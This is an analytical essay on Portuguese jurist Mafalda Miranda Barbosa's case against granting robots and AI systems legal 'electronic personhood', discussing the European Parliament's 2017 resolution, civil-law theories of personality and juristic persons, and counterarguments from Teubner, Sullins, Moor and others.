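# Mafalda Miranda Barbosa's case against electronic personhood for robots and AI systems

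## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal and Barbosa's answer

Electronic personhood is the idea that a robot or an AI system could have its own legal personality, meaning that it could hold legal rights and duties as human beings and companies do. On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be held responsible for the damage they cause.

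Mafalda Miranda Barbosa, a civil-law scholar at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, replied nine months later that the law should not create electronic persons. In her view, a robot lacks the dignity that obliges the law to recognise every human being as a person, and giving it legal personality would serve none of the human interests that justify treating companies as legal persons. The only use she saw for the status was to relieve the people behind a machine of responsibility, which she thought contrary to the meaning of law.

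### What the Parliament asked for

The proposal began in the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. According to Nevejans's *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study for that committee, the members set up a working group on robotics in 2015, and the group delivered its draft on 31 May 2016. Mady Delvaux was the rapporteur, the member in charge of the text. The full Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017 under procedure number 2015/2103(INL).

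The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) covers topics from hospital ethics committees to the future of employment. Paragraph 59, in the part on liability, lists six legal solutions for the Commission to examine when assessing the impact of a future law. Five dealt with insurance and compensation funds. The last, (f), was a specific legal status for robots "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament added that electronic personality might apply wherever robots decide autonomously or deal independently with third parties.

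António Pinto Monteiro, a colleague of Barbosa's at Coimbra, read the proposed status narrowly. In his contribution to the Centro de Direito do Consumo's *Direito e Robótica* (2020), he described electronic personality as a device for liability alone, which would not turn robots into subjects of law. The closing words of letter (f) fit that reading badly, because a robot that "interacts with third parties" may be negotiating a contract with them. Elsewhere in the resolution, the Parliament worried about machines that choose their counterparties and conclude contracts. Barbosa assumed the wider meaning. She granted that the debate was about liability and not about giving robots rights, but held that nobody can be liable without first being a separate subject to whom the law can attach a duty, so the question of whether a robot can be liable already includes the question of whether it can be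 a person.

The resolution was not legally binding. The Commission did not have to propose anything, but, as EUbusiness reported before the vote, it had to give reasons if it refused. In paragraph 59(f), the Parliament asked the Commission only to study electronic personhood as an option. The Parliament requested a directive in paragraph 65, to be based on recommendations in an annex. The annex's recommendations on civil liability include compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund but do not mention electronic persons. In paragraph 56, the Parliament stated that, at least for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human, not a robot.

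Still, the status of electronic person is one of only three examples of liability options in the European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

Barbosa found it incongruous that the Parliament, in paragraph 59, considered both electronic personhood and funds financed by the makers and owners of robots. If the robot itself is liable for the damage, its owner would seem to have no reason to pay into a fund. The objection would be stronger if the Parliament had recommended both at once, but paragraph 59 lists possibilities to explore, which need not all be compatible.

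### The liability worry

Letter (f) arose from the fear of a liability gap, in which an autonomous system harms someone and the existing rules identify nobody who must pay. The resolution's recitals, which give the reasons for its requests, explain how such a gap could arise. In recital AB the Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the less one can regard them as simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user. It asked whether the ordinary rules would then be enough, particularly where nobody can trace the harm to a specific human being. In recital AF it went further, stating that where a robot can take autonomous decisions, the traditional rules "will not suffice" because they would not make it possible to identify the party who owes compensation.

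Barbosa took the difficulty seriously and illustrated it with a self-driving car that causes an accident. The victim can seek compensation from the producer, but the product liability rules then in force required the victim to prove a defect, and the behaviour that caused the crash may be normal for a machine built to learn. The owner or user may also be liable. Portuguese law makes whoever has effective control of a vehicle liable for road accidents even without fault, yet it is unclear who has that control when the car acts on its own. An owner who neglected to update the software might be at fault, but this resolves only some cases. For machines other than vehicles, Barbosa found no rule of strict liability (a duty to compensate without proof of fault) that the victim could rely on.

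The Parliament nevertheless claims more in recital AF than it had shown. In recital AD, it acknowledged that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Extending strict liability to the operator of every autonomous robot would ensure that someone had to pay, without making the robot a person. The liability concern is therefore a good reason to change the rules, but a much weaker reason to choose letter (f) over the five options listed before it.

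### Persons, personality and capacity

Barbosa argues as a civil lawyer, and some of the dispute depends on concepts that civil lawyers take for granted. The Portuguese Civil Code of 1966 follows a German model and centres on the "legal relationship", such as the one between a buyer and a seller. Every legal relationship has subjects. Barbosa's *O Código Civil português e os sujeitos da relação jurídica* (2019) starts from the two kinds of subject the Code recognises, which are natural persons (human beings) and juristic persons (organisations such as companies, associations and foundations).

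They share legal personality, the abstract capacity to hold rights and duties. A company can own a warehouse, owe money to a bank and defend itself in court under its own name. Under present law, cars and robots are things, so they can do none of this.

Personality concerns whether someone can hold rights and duties at all, while capacity concerns which ones they can hold and whether they can exercise them without help. Portuguese lawyers call the capacity to hold rights *capacidade de gozo* and the capacity to exercise them *capacidade de exercício*. A newborn who inherits a house owns it from that moment, because under article 66 of the Code personality begins with complete birth and life. But the child cannot sell the house, and the parents act on the child's behalf until the child is old enough.

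Barbosa reports that defenders of electronic personhood point to robots' ability to learn, adapt and decide, and argue that some robots are more intelligent than small children or people in a coma. But a patient in a coma still has personality despite being unable to act. If human beings keep their personality without any of these abilities, then human personality cannot depend on them, and a machine does not acquire personality just by having them.

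Barbosa writes that the law *recognises* the personality of natural persons rather than *attributing* it to them. It recognises their personhood (*pessoalidade*), by which she means the ethical status of a human being, which exists before any statute. The law does attribute personality to juristic persons, however, so supporters of personhood for robots will naturally ask why it could not do the same for robots.

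### Barbosa's texts from 2017 to 2024

Barbosa earned her doctorate at Coimbra, teaches in its law faculty and belongs to its research institute, the Instituto Jurídico. Electronic personhood involves both of her subjects, civil liability and the general theory of civil law, on which she has written a textbook.

Barbosa first set out her case on 16 November 2017 at a congress in Coimbra called "Direito e Robótica" (Law and Robotics). Nathalie Nevejans, who had advised the Committee on Legal Affairs against electronic personality in her 2016 study, was scheduled to speak on paragraph 59(f), and Robert Gray, a former head of that committee's secretariat, on the resolution as a whole. Barbosa's paper was titled "Inteligência artificial, e-persons e direito: desafios e perspetivas" (Artificial intelligence, e-persons and law: challenges and perspectives). The Centro de Direito do Consumo, the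 faculty's consumer law centre, printed it in August 2020 in a special issue of its journal, *Estudos de Direito do Consumidor*. Barbosa notes that she made some changes and additions to the talk, but she cites nothing later than 2017, so the printed text is probably a fair guide to what she argued that year.

Barbosa's paper contains two errors that can mislead readers following up its references. It gives the resolution's number as 2015/2013(INL) instead of 2015/2103(INL). Its second-to-last footnote also presents Nevejans's study as the Commission's reply to the draft resolution, but the Parliament's own services published the study. The Parliament's own expert had therefore advised it against creating electronic persons before it voted.

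In her 2019 article, Barbosa asked more broadly who can be a subject of law, and considered robots alongside animals and unborn children. Discussing the unborn, she argued that the law may not deny any human being the status of person. She also warned against measuring human beings on a scale of personhood, because some would then count for less. This concern is connected to her refusal to grant machines personhood on the basis of their abilities, since a test that a robot could pass could also exclude human beings who fail it.

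Over the next two years she worked mostly on who should pay when an AI system does harm. *Robots advisors e responsabilidade civil* (Barbosa, 2020) dealt with automated investment advice, and further articles dealt with fault and causation. She also supervised Vasconcelos's *Inteligência Artificial* (2020), a Coimbra master's thesis on AI and legal personality.

Barbosa brought both lines of work together in a general account of AI in private law, *Inteligência artificial. Entre a utopia e a distopia* (Artificial intelligence. Between utopia and dystopia). The Coimbra publisher Gestlegal published it in 2021 and released a second edition in 2024. In the second edition, the opening chapter rejects electronic personhood in about fifty pages. The chapter on civil liability is nearly twice as long and follows European law from the 2017 resolution to the later proposals. Other chapters cover biohacking,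 data protection, disinformation, arbitration, algorithmic judges and employment.

On 18 January 2024, she lectured on the question to the Class of Letters of the Lisbon Academy of Sciences, where many of her listeners were not lawyers. Barbosa (2024), in *Direitos da pessoa “digital” ou direitos na época digital?*, asks whether an algorithm can be "a person for the law" (in translation) and closely follows the plan of the book's first chapter. She had dealt with her opponents' arguments in a few pages in 2017, but now she tried to explain why people find them attractive. She blamed a philosophy that reduces the human being to reason, and reason to calculation; an impoverished idea of autonomy, reinforced by neuroscientists who regard free choice as an illusion; and a legal tradition that treats personality as a technical label a legislator may attach to anything. Besides liability, she named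 another practical motive, the search for an owner for the inventions and works that AI systems generate.

### An answer for the present and an answer for the future

In the congress paper, Barbosa answers the question of electronic personhood first for the machines of her own day and then for those that futurists predict.

For present technology, Barbosa argues by elimination. The law has two grounds for personality: the dignity of human beings, which it must recognise, and the usefulness to human beings of letting an organisation act as a person. She finds that neither applies to robots. She adds that a robot with no assets cannot pay for the damage it does, so a human being must bear the cost in any event. Pinto Monteiro saw the same difficulty and still said that he had no answer, for the time being, on electronic personality. His hesitation is understandable, because a legislator could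 remove this difficulty by requiring somebody to endow each robot with money. Barbosa's argument therefore depends on her claim that neither ground applies.

Barbosa says that this answer makes sense only for the technology we know, so she also considers predictions. She relies on the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected an age in which machines have feelings and human beings are no longer tied to a single biological body. She takes the idea of uploading from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Uploading would involve scanning a particular brain in detail, reconstructing its network of neurons and running the result on a computer, so that the mind survives as software, in a robot body or as an avatar. Barbosa concedes that in such a world the question of a robot's personality or liability "may come to make sense" (in translation).

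She then withdraws most of the concession. She argues that the question would make sense only if law were merely a technique for keeping order among whatever beings share the world. She follows the Coimbra legal philosopher António Castanheira Neves, for whom rules count as law only if they rest on the dignity of the human person. Lawyers usually ask *quid iuris*, what the law provides for a given case. Barbosa wants them also to ask *quid ius*, what makes something law, and to consider only solutions consistent with the answer.

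Barbosa argues that future robots will also be things, but her answer depends on whether the machine includes a human mind. She wants the law to forbid merging a human mind with a computer, because this would turn a human being into a thing. A machine without a human mind, she says, cannot act ethically however sophisticated it becomes, because it only carries out procedures that people have programmed.

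One can defend a ban on mergers without knowing whether uploading will ever work, but the claim that no future machine could act ethically requires an argument about every machine that anyone might build. Barbosa makes that claim a few pages after repeating, with little sign of doubt, the forecast that computers will soon feel emotions. By 2024 she had become more sceptical of the forecasters. In the Academy lecture she doubts that a mind could run apart from its body, and even that anyone will achieve what Kurzweil calls strong AI. She then repeats that the law should not allow everything that turns out to be possible.

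## Whether autonomous systems resemble human persons

If autonomous systems were like human beings in the respects that matter, the law would have the same reason to recognise both as persons. In her lecture to the Lisbon Academy, Barbosa sets out the arguments for this likeness at length and then rejects them. Any objection to her below that is not attributed to a named critic does not come from the published debate.

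### The case for resemblance

Some machines do better on many performance tests than newborns and comatose patients, who are legal persons. Anyone who thinks intelligence gives human beings their special standing must therefore either accept such machines as persons or explain why machines have to meet a standard that some human beings do not.

Defenders of the likeness can also avoid the question of whether a machine has a mind. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, proposed three tests based on behaviour. The robot must act without another agent's direct control. Its behaviour must be so complex that observers can explain it only by ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm. They must also be able to make sense of that behaviour only by assuming that the robot has a responsibility to someone. The robot's intentions and beliefs may be only apparent, and it need not be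 conscious. Sullins argued that a robot caring for elderly patients would be a moral agent, just as a human nurse is, if it did a nurse's work and understood its role in the health care system. He admitted that nobody had yet built such a robot.

Sullins also answered the objection that a robot only does what its programmers made it do. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord had illustrated this objection with PERI, a laboratory robot that could either hold a globe (representing a good act) or drop it (a bad one). PERI's program determined which it did, and adding a random factor would make the robot unpredictable but not free. Sullins replied that culture, upbringing and brain chemistry shape people in much the same way. If PERI lacks free will for this reason, people may lack it too, so he did not require free will for moral agency.

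In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor distinguished degrees of ethical agency. An ethical impact agent merely has good or bad effects, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine, has safeguards built in. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to varied situations and works out what to do when they conflict. A full ethical agent does this too, but also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult. Moor thought that a robot could become an explicit ethical agent without being conscious, just as a computer can play chess well without consciousness.

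Neither Sullins nor Moor supports electronic personhood as firmly as Barbosa's summary of the case for it might suggest. Sullins argued that a robot could be a moral agent without being a person, but he held that a robot that passed all his tests would have rights and responsibilities, which in law would require legal personality. Moor reserved the word "person" for full ethical agents and did not expect robots to become such agents in the foreseeable future. He thought that lesser ethical robots would have no rights and that their owners could repair or reprogram them.

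Another argument for the resemblance rests on doubts about human free will. Some neuroscientists hold that unconscious brain processes settle each decision before the person is aware of making it. If they are right, a human being chooses no more freely than a program does, so a robot's programming is no reason to deny the resemblance.

### Freedom, responsibility and care for others

Barbosa begins her reply with personhood, a status that the law recognises in every human being but does not confer. She follows the Coimbra civil lawyer Orlando de Carvalho in holding that being a subject of law does not come in degrees.

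Her account of this status draws on Christian thought. In Greek theatre, the word later translated as "person" meant an actor's mask. Early theologians adapted the idea to describe God as one nature in three persons, each defined by its relation to the others. The Father, for example, is Father only because there is a Son. Human beings, made in God's image, would then also be persons through their relations. Barbosa takes from the theologian Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, the idea that a spirit becomes itself by being with others.

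The Portuguese legal scholar Diogo Costa Gonçalves connects personhood with responsibility. He thinks that only human beings can incur guilt or earn merit, because they possess themselves and so govern their own acts. They can also choose ends that destroy them. Barbosa concludes that people cannot learn how to treat one another from a description of human nature alone, and that law also needs a foundation in values.

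Barbosa draws on Castanheira Neves, who distinguished needing other people from respecting them. People who depend on each other for food, language and culture can still be completely indifferent to one another. Respect requires each to recognise the other as an end in themselves. For Castanheira Neves, freedom therefore involves much more than choosing among options: it means taking responsibility for oneself within a community of equals.

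Barbosa describes the autonomy of machines as merely technological, drawing on a distinction made by the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. A self-driving car chooses its own route in the sense that a chain of physical causes runs from its sensors to its movements without outside help. But it does not set its own rules, which Ganascia says come from the programmer. Barbosa applies the same point to ethical choices in her paper for the Centro de Direito do Consumo. The machine also lacks care for others, and such care may even conflict with the efficiency it was built to achieve.

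Barbosa therefore thinks that comparing autonomous systems to human persons degrades human beings, because it reduces their autonomy to a bare ability to choose. In her view, a machine's outperforming a newborn or a comatose patient doesn't support the case for its personhood, since these humans' status as persons doesn't depend on ability.

### Libet's experiment

Barbosa also has to defend human freedom, since her contrast fails if human beings are not free either. She discusses the best-known experiment in this field. In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked volunteers to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot of light circle a clock face. The volunteers reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of electrical activity, called the readiness potential.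 When the volunteers had not planned the movement in advance, this activity began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, but they reported first feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before. The brain thus seemed to start preparing the movement roughly a third of a second before the person knew of any decision.

Barbosa takes her objections from Joaquim Braga, who criticised reductionism in neuroscience in a 2014 article. Libet's volunteers had only one movement to make, so they never chose between different actions. They could also have moved at another moment, and people often decide on something and put it off. Braga accuses neuroscientists of confusing an action with the readiness to perform it, and of ignoring the setting in which people decide and the many acts of will that never lead to a movement. Brain scans can show that a region becomes active during a thought,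 but not that the region produced the thought. Barbosa adds that freedom includes weighing other people's interests, which no scan can capture.

These are good reasons to doubt that Libet's results apply to a decision such as whether to keep a promise, but they do not show that such decisions are free. Barbosa's evidence for freedom is that people with the same genes and surroundings lead different lives. But no two people have exactly the same surroundings, so a determinist would expect differences too.

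Barbosa gives a stronger reply before she discusses Libet. If determinism were true, it would undermine human responsibility, except in the thin sense of making someone answer for the consequences. It would not make machines responsible, and showing that neither people nor machines are free would not give machines dignity.

Compatibilism is a harder problem for Barbosa, who mentions it only in passing. Compatibilists believe that a person whose choices have prior causes can still be free in the way that responsibility requires. If they are right, Barbosa cannot disqualify machines, as she does, by saying that an algorithm could not have acted otherwise. Her case would then have to rest on the machine's lack of care for others.

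### The human being as calculator

Barbosa argues that the likeness seems plausible because human beings have been reduced to calculators, a change she traces through the history of philosophy. Ancient and medieval thinkers prized reason, but they understood it broadly and saw people as members of a community. After Descartes and the Enlightenment, she argues, reason came to mean deduction, and the person came to be seen as a consciousness closed in on itself. Once intelligence means handling information, a machine can have more of it than a human being. The jurist Grégor Puppinck adds that if dignity comes from the mind alone, people with less developed minds will have less dignity. Barbosa suspects that this is why a culture that grades embryos and the sick on a scale of personhood is also willing to consider algorithms as persons.

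The history is too simple. Descartes himself argued in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever people said to it. Deduction also doesn't describe systems that learn from examples well, and Barbosa herself, following Ganascia, refers to automatic induction in her first footnote. Even a correct history of an idea would not show that the idea is false.

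She sees transhumanism as the end point of the same development. Transhumanists want to use technology to lengthen life, raise intelligence and control emotions, and some hope to leave the biological body behind. Kurzweil, for example, expected people to be able to change their bodies at will by the 2030s or 2040, and later moved the date to 2045. An uploaded mind would be a machine with a human being's memories and personality, so Barbosa could no longer say that nothing in it was human.

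She doubts that uploading is feasible because it treats the mind as software that could run on any hardware, when the connections between nerve cells belong to the body in which they form. Ganascia compares the hope of escaping the body to Gnosticism, an ancient religious movement that held that the mind had to leave the material world to fulfil itself. Her doubts have some scientific support. Gunkel and Wales (2021), in *Debate*, an exchange between a philosopher and a Christian scholar, noted that nobody could yet simulate a human brain, because the map of its connections was missing and researchers did not fully understand what the brain's situation in a body contributes. These gaps make uploading a remote prospect but do not show that it is impossible.

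Barbosa argues that uploading would turn a human being into a thing and interfere with a personal development that properly ends in death. She accepts that a soul may live on without its body but says that this is not a matter for the law.

Suppose somebody broke the ban Barbosa wants on mind uploading, and the uploaded person remembered their past life and asked not to be deleted. In the congress paper, she mentions the ban on human cloning as a precedent. But a cloned child would obviously be a person, even if the cloning was illegal. To treat the uploaded person differently, Barbosa has to maintain that no person can exist without a living body, and she asserts this more than she argues for it.

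### Whether a missing ability can exclude machines

Barbosa says that a machine is not a person because it is unable to act ethically, but she also says that a comatose patient is a person despite the same inability. These claims are in tension, so she needs another reason to exclude the machine.

Barbosa could answer that the patient is human, but on its own this only repeats the conclusion. Jordan Wales, the Christian scholar in the debate, gives a better answer. Like Barbosa, he believes that people recognise moral personhood rather than confer it. Following the German philosopher Robert Spaemann, he grounds it in belonging to a kind whose mature members ordinarily have the relevant capacities. Infants and severely disabled adults belong to such a kind. In Spaemann's account, we see severely disabled adults as patients in need of help, not as things or animals of another species. We do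 not see a robot vacuum cleaner as a person whom illness has prevented from caring about others.

Wales's principle makes Barbosa's two claims consistent, but she wants to exclude machines permanently, and the principle excludes them only as long as no kind of machine has mature members capable of responsibility and care. If engineers ever created such a kind, the principle would include all its members, even those that did not work properly.

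Hakli and Mäkelä make a secular argument for a similar claim in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. They start from the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends on a being's history as well as its abilities. They argue that even a robot with every capacity moral agency usually requires would not be autonomous, and so not responsible, because it was engineered. Sullins would presumably reply that parents and teachers also shape a child's values. In any case, a being can lack responsibility and still have dignity, as infants do. Barbosa herself worries, out of concern for the child's dignity, that parents might use technology to select their children's traits, so she cannot believe that being designed takes dignity away.

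### Whether the argument needs theology

In her 2017 paper, Barbosa cites the neuroscientist António Damásio for the view that a robot will always lack feelings, and adds that it will lack a soul. A secular legislature could not base a law on the absence of a soul, so it matters how much of her argument would convince someone who does not share her faith.

Barbosa answers by citing the Italian legal philosopher Francesco D'Agostino, who describes law as secular and valid across cultures, though not free of values. People who disagree deeply about morality can still talk and reach agreements, but D'Agostino says they must first recognise each other as persons, alike and equal in worth. Equality, freedom and tolerance all depend on this recognition, which doesn't require belief in God. Barbosa adds that Jewish and Christian ideas have influenced all of Western culture, so human dignity remains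 connected with care for others even where people have abandoned the theology.

D'Agostino gives a plausible secular reason why human beings owe each other respect, but he does much less to show that they owe it *only* to each other. He calls dialogue a uniquely human experience, but the dispute is about whether a machine could take part in it. Barbosa also makes the secular version harder to accept when she writes, just before introducing him, that the necessary values lead to a Christian understanding of transcendence.

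Barbosa's appeal to Western culture can also be challenged because other cultures understand personhood differently. Gunkel and Wales point out that the usual definitions of a person, from Boethius in the sixth century to Locke, describe an individual with certain faculties and are European and Christian in origin. In several African traditions, including Ubuntu, a human being becomes a person through life in a community, and the philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti called personhood "something which has to be achieved". On this view, a community might one day make persons of the robots it lives with. Wales resists a purely social definition because, as Gunkel acknowledges, societies find it easy to deny personhood to certain groups.

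Barbosa shares this objection, but she too thinks that persons exist in relation to others. She differs from the social view in treating this relation as a duty rather than a fact about how people live. Someone may be very attached to a robot but have no relation with it in her sense, because the robot does not recognise them as a person. She fears that people who lived among machines with the status of subjects would lose the human contact through which they come to know themselves. Wales similarly worries that spending time with robots might distort people's capacity for empathy.

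### Facts about machines and the value of persons

The claim that human beings have a dignity that the law must respect is a value judgement, which no experiment could refute, but Barbosa's claims about machines can be tested against evidence. In the lecture she writes that AI works by accumulating knowledge, always depends on the programmer's inputs, and cannot interpret creatively or judge right and wrong.

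Part of this is now out of date. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Erdős expected the maximum number of pairs of points lying exactly one unit apart in a plane to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model's developers cannot have given it the answer, because nobody knew it, so the result is hard to describe as the mere accumulation of knowledge.

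Barbosa could reply that by interpretation she meant grasping meaning. She says, again following Ganascia, that AI processes language mechanically and has no access to its meaning, and an original proof does not show whether the system that found it understood anything. But if nothing a machine achieves could be evidence against her claim, she cannot use machines' failures as evidence for it.

Moral judgement raises the same difficulty. Moor proposed to test a robot's ethical competence by comparing its decisions with those of human beings and asking it for its reasons. A robot could pass this test without caring about anyone. The philosopher John Danaher thinks that if a robot behaves as a good friend would, we are as justified in believing in its goodwill as we are with a human friend. Wales compares this to a planetarium, where a naive visitor may be justified in believing that the stars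 overhead are real even though they are a projection. Wales expects AI systems in the near future to have no inner life, though he grants that philosophers disagree about whether an artefact could ever be conscious. Barbosa's claim that machines cannot care about others depends partly on this question, which she does not discuss.

The Erdős result does not affect Barbosa's argument about value. On her account, a great mathematician has no more dignity than someone who cannot count, so a machine does not come closer to being a person by solving a famous problem. She did not need to say that AI cannot be creative, and saying it makes human dignity seem to depend on what machines cannot do, which is close to the view she criticises.

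## Whether the law could make robots persons as it does companies

A company has no mind or feelings, yet it can own land and sue its debtors. Supporters of electronic personhood can therefore argue, without comparing machines to human beings, that legal personality is a tool that legislators made for organisations and could extend to machines wherever that would be useful. The legal scholar Claudio Novelli makes a functionalist argument of this kind for AI personhood under civil law, focusing on liability.

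Barbosa accepts that the law can give legal personality to things other than human beings, but only for a reason based on human interests, and she finds no good reason of that kind for robots.

### Teubner's proposal

In her Academy lecture, Barbosa responds to Gunther Teubner, an emeritus professor of private law and legal sociology in Frankfurt. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte*, Teubner (2018) argued that software agents (programs that make decisions on someone's behalf) create three new risks, each calling for a different legal status. He did not want to make these agents full legal persons.

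The *autonomy risk* arises when a program makes a decision that nobody could have predicted. Teubner would give such a program limited legal personality, enough to represent its user. The *association risk* arises when a person and a program work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, as when a lawyer and an AI system rewrite the same contract dozens of times. Teubner would have the law treat the pair as a single association, which would itself be a party to contracts and liable for harm. The *network risk* arises when many programs interact, as on a stock exchange, and nobody can tell which of them caused a loss. He would have the law put all the participants in a compulsory risk pool, which would have to pay for the loss. In his English summary, *Digital Personhood* (2018), Teubner adds that the three solutions could exist side by side.

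In a short essay in German, Teubner (2019) bases the parallel with companies on a sociological account of organisations. Following sociologists such as Niklas Luhmann, he describes a company as a chain of messages, whereas most people think of it as a group of human beings. The company becomes an actor once these messages include a description of the company itself and people attribute actions to it. He sees a software agent as a flow of information to which people attribute actions in the same way, so it does not matter whether it has intelligence, empathy or a soul. For legal purposes, he considers a program autonomous if it has to choose between alternatives by weighing several criteria, and if its programmer can correct its behaviour but cannot predict it or explain it afterwards.

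Suppose a company's purchasing program orders 500 chairs that no employee asked for. The prevailing view among German lawyers is that the company itself placed the order. Teubner calls this an untenable fiction, because the company had handed the decision over to the program. He would treat the program as having placed the order in the company's name, as a human representative would, and the company would still have to pay for the chairs.

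He makes a similar argument about mistakes. Under section 278 of the German Civil Code, a company that uses an employee to perform a contract is liable if the employee breaches it. If a program makes the same mistake, the company can escape liability by proving that it did nothing wrong itself, because on the prevailing view a program cannot be a helper in the legal sense. If the program had limited personality, its misconduct would count as a breach and the company would be liable.

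In this part of the proposal, the program never pays for anything. Its personality makes the user liable in more cases than before, so Barbosa's complaint that electronic persons would let human beings escape responsibility does not apply. A better objection is that legislators could get the same result without personality, by making companies liable for their programs as they are for their employees. Marietta Auer (2019) replied to Teubner that partial legal capacity was neither necessary nor suitable for dealing with the risks he had identified.

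Teubner considered strict liability as an alternative but found it a poor model. It deals with the lawful use of dangerous things and usually excludes purely financial losses, whereas software agents do harm by making wrong decisions. But this only shows that the law needs a new liability rule, which can make the user pay for a program's wrong decisions without making the program a person. Beckers and Teubner later argued in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (2023) for several liability regimes, matched to different types of machine behaviour.

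### Slaves and software agents

The legal theorist Ugo Pagallo compares robots to Roman slaves, whom the law classed as things even though they traded for their masters and played a crucial part in commerce. In her paper for the Centro de Direito do Consumo, Barbosa notes that some writers therefore prefer to speak of "e-servants", which would have partial legal personality. A Roman master could let a slave trade with a separate fund, the *peculium*, and was then generally liable for the slave's debts only up to its value. The master had a form of limited liability even though the slave was not a person, which suggests that a robot's owner could have it without the robot becoming an electronic person.

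Barbosa mentions the comparison between robots and Roman slaves only in footnotes. On her account, slaves were persons whom Roman law failed to recognise, whereas robots are not persons. The history of slavery can then show how commerce worked through agents without legal standing, but it gives no reason to grant legal standing to robots.

She also cites American work on the subject. In 1992, Lawrence Solum considered whether the amendment that abolished slavery in the United States could support legal personality for some artificial agents. Chopra and White concluded in *Artificial Agents* that lawyers need not, and should not, treat such agents as persons to account for the contracts the agents make.

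Portuguese law already covers automated contracts without treating the software as a person. Article 33 of Decree-Law 7/2004 applies ordinary contract law to contracts made without human intervention and adapts the rules on mistake. A programming error counts as a mistake in forming an intention, and a malfunction as a mistake in expressing it. Barbosa's colleague Francisco Pereira Coelho rejected the idea that a program could be a representative, and analysed it in terms of the *núncio*, a messenger who passes on someone else's decision. That analysis fits a program that sends a fixed order every Monday better than one that chooses the supplier and negotiates the price.

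Suppose a consumer lets a software agent shop for her through her online accounts. The seller can charge her account whether or not the law treats the agent as a person. If the agent buys the wrong thing, she and the seller may disagree about who should bear the loss, but making the agent a person would not settle the dispute.

### What kind of person a company is

Barbosa goes back to the German theories of the juristic person to decide whether a robot could be a person in the way a company is. In 1840, Friedrich Carl von Savigny described a juristic person as a non-human subject of legal relations that the law treats as a human being for a particular purpose. Lawyers call this the fiction theory. The Portuguese civil lawyer António Menezes Cordeiro thinks Savigny wanted to distinguish human beings, the only true subjects of rights, from entities that the law admitted for technical reasons,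 and did not mean that the law was pretending. Later lawyers kept the technique but lost sight of this ethical concern.

Otto von Gierke reacted against them, holding that an association was a real organism, distinct from its members and built rather like a human being. Carlos Mota Pinto, another Portuguese civil lawyer, objected that the law can grant personality without first finding a body with a will and a spirit. He also rejected the fiction theory, arguing that legal personality is always a legal concept, so the law can give it to a company without pretending that the company is human.

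Other theorists looked for a feature that all juristic persons share, such as a will, a stock of assets or an organisation, but Menezes Cordeiro concluded that they had not found one. He describes a juristic person as a set of rules that apply to the human beings involved. When a company owns a warehouse, the warehouse belongs to the company's members, though not in the way their own houses do. This technical account seems to favour electronic personhood, since legislators can write rules about anything, but a robot has no members, so it is hard to say who would hold its rights, unless it were simply the owner.

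Barbosa thinks a juristic person is more than a legal technique. She follows the civil lawyer Manuel de Andrade, who denied that the personality of organisations was a legal form "suspended in the void" (in translation). In everyday life, people already thought of organisations as units, and lawyers took the idea from them. Barbosa concludes that the law creates juristic persons, but always out of something real, which she calls a substrate. The substrate varies with the type of juristic person, but it includes the purpose around which the organisation forms, which must serve interests that human beings share.

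The requirement that a legal person have a substrate does little to exclude robots. A foundation has no members and may consist of little more than money set aside for a purpose, and a robot is at least as real as a foundation. Teubner could add that people already treat software agents as actors in everyday life. Barbosa's case therefore depends on the other requirement, that legal personality serve human interests.

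### Whose interests an electronic person would serve

Barbosa finds no human interest that the law would protect better by making robots persons. In the congress paper, she supports this with long quotations from the study for the Parliament in which Nevejans called the idea of legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

Nevejans argued that a company can act in law only because human beings represent it. If a human being also represents the robot, electronic personhood is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If nobody does, a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own would have to act in law by itself, which Nevejans considered impossible then and probably for a long time to come. She added that insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would help victims far more.

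The first half of the dilemma would also count against companies. Human beings stand behind every company, and the company is still useful because it keeps its assets and debts separate from theirs. The second half depends on the premise that a legal actor must be conscious, which supporters of a purely functional personality deny. Nevejans herself observed that the Parliament's draft did not depend on robots being conscious. Her remark about insurance is more persuasive because it holds under any theory of personality.

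In the lecture, Barbosa considers whether legal personality would help settle who owns the works that AI systems generate. She points out that a company can own intellectual property because it can profit from it, while software by itself cannot, so the only question left is which human being or company should receive the economic benefit. Teubner himself, she notes, admits that personality for algorithms would make sense only if they had their own resources and could seek profit for themselves.

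Two groups might still have an interest in electronic personhood. Victims want somebody they can easily identify and sue, and people who build or buy robots want to know the most they can lose. Barbosa treats the builders' and buyers' interest as a wish to escape responsibility. Yet company law protects the same interest for investors, who normally risk only what they put in. Legislators accept this because it encourages people to start businesses.

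### The liability shield

According to Barbosa, Teubner himself compares electronic persons to companies. He dismisses the fear that electronic persons would shield humans from liability, pointing out that limited companies do the same.

She answers that the shield in company law applies to debts, whereas the dispute about robots concerns wrongful harm. If a company's driver negligently injures a pedestrian, the driver remains personally liable, and the company's liability gives the pedestrian an additional guarantee. When a company owes money under a contract, it is the only debtor, but unlike an algorithm, it has its own assets to pay with.

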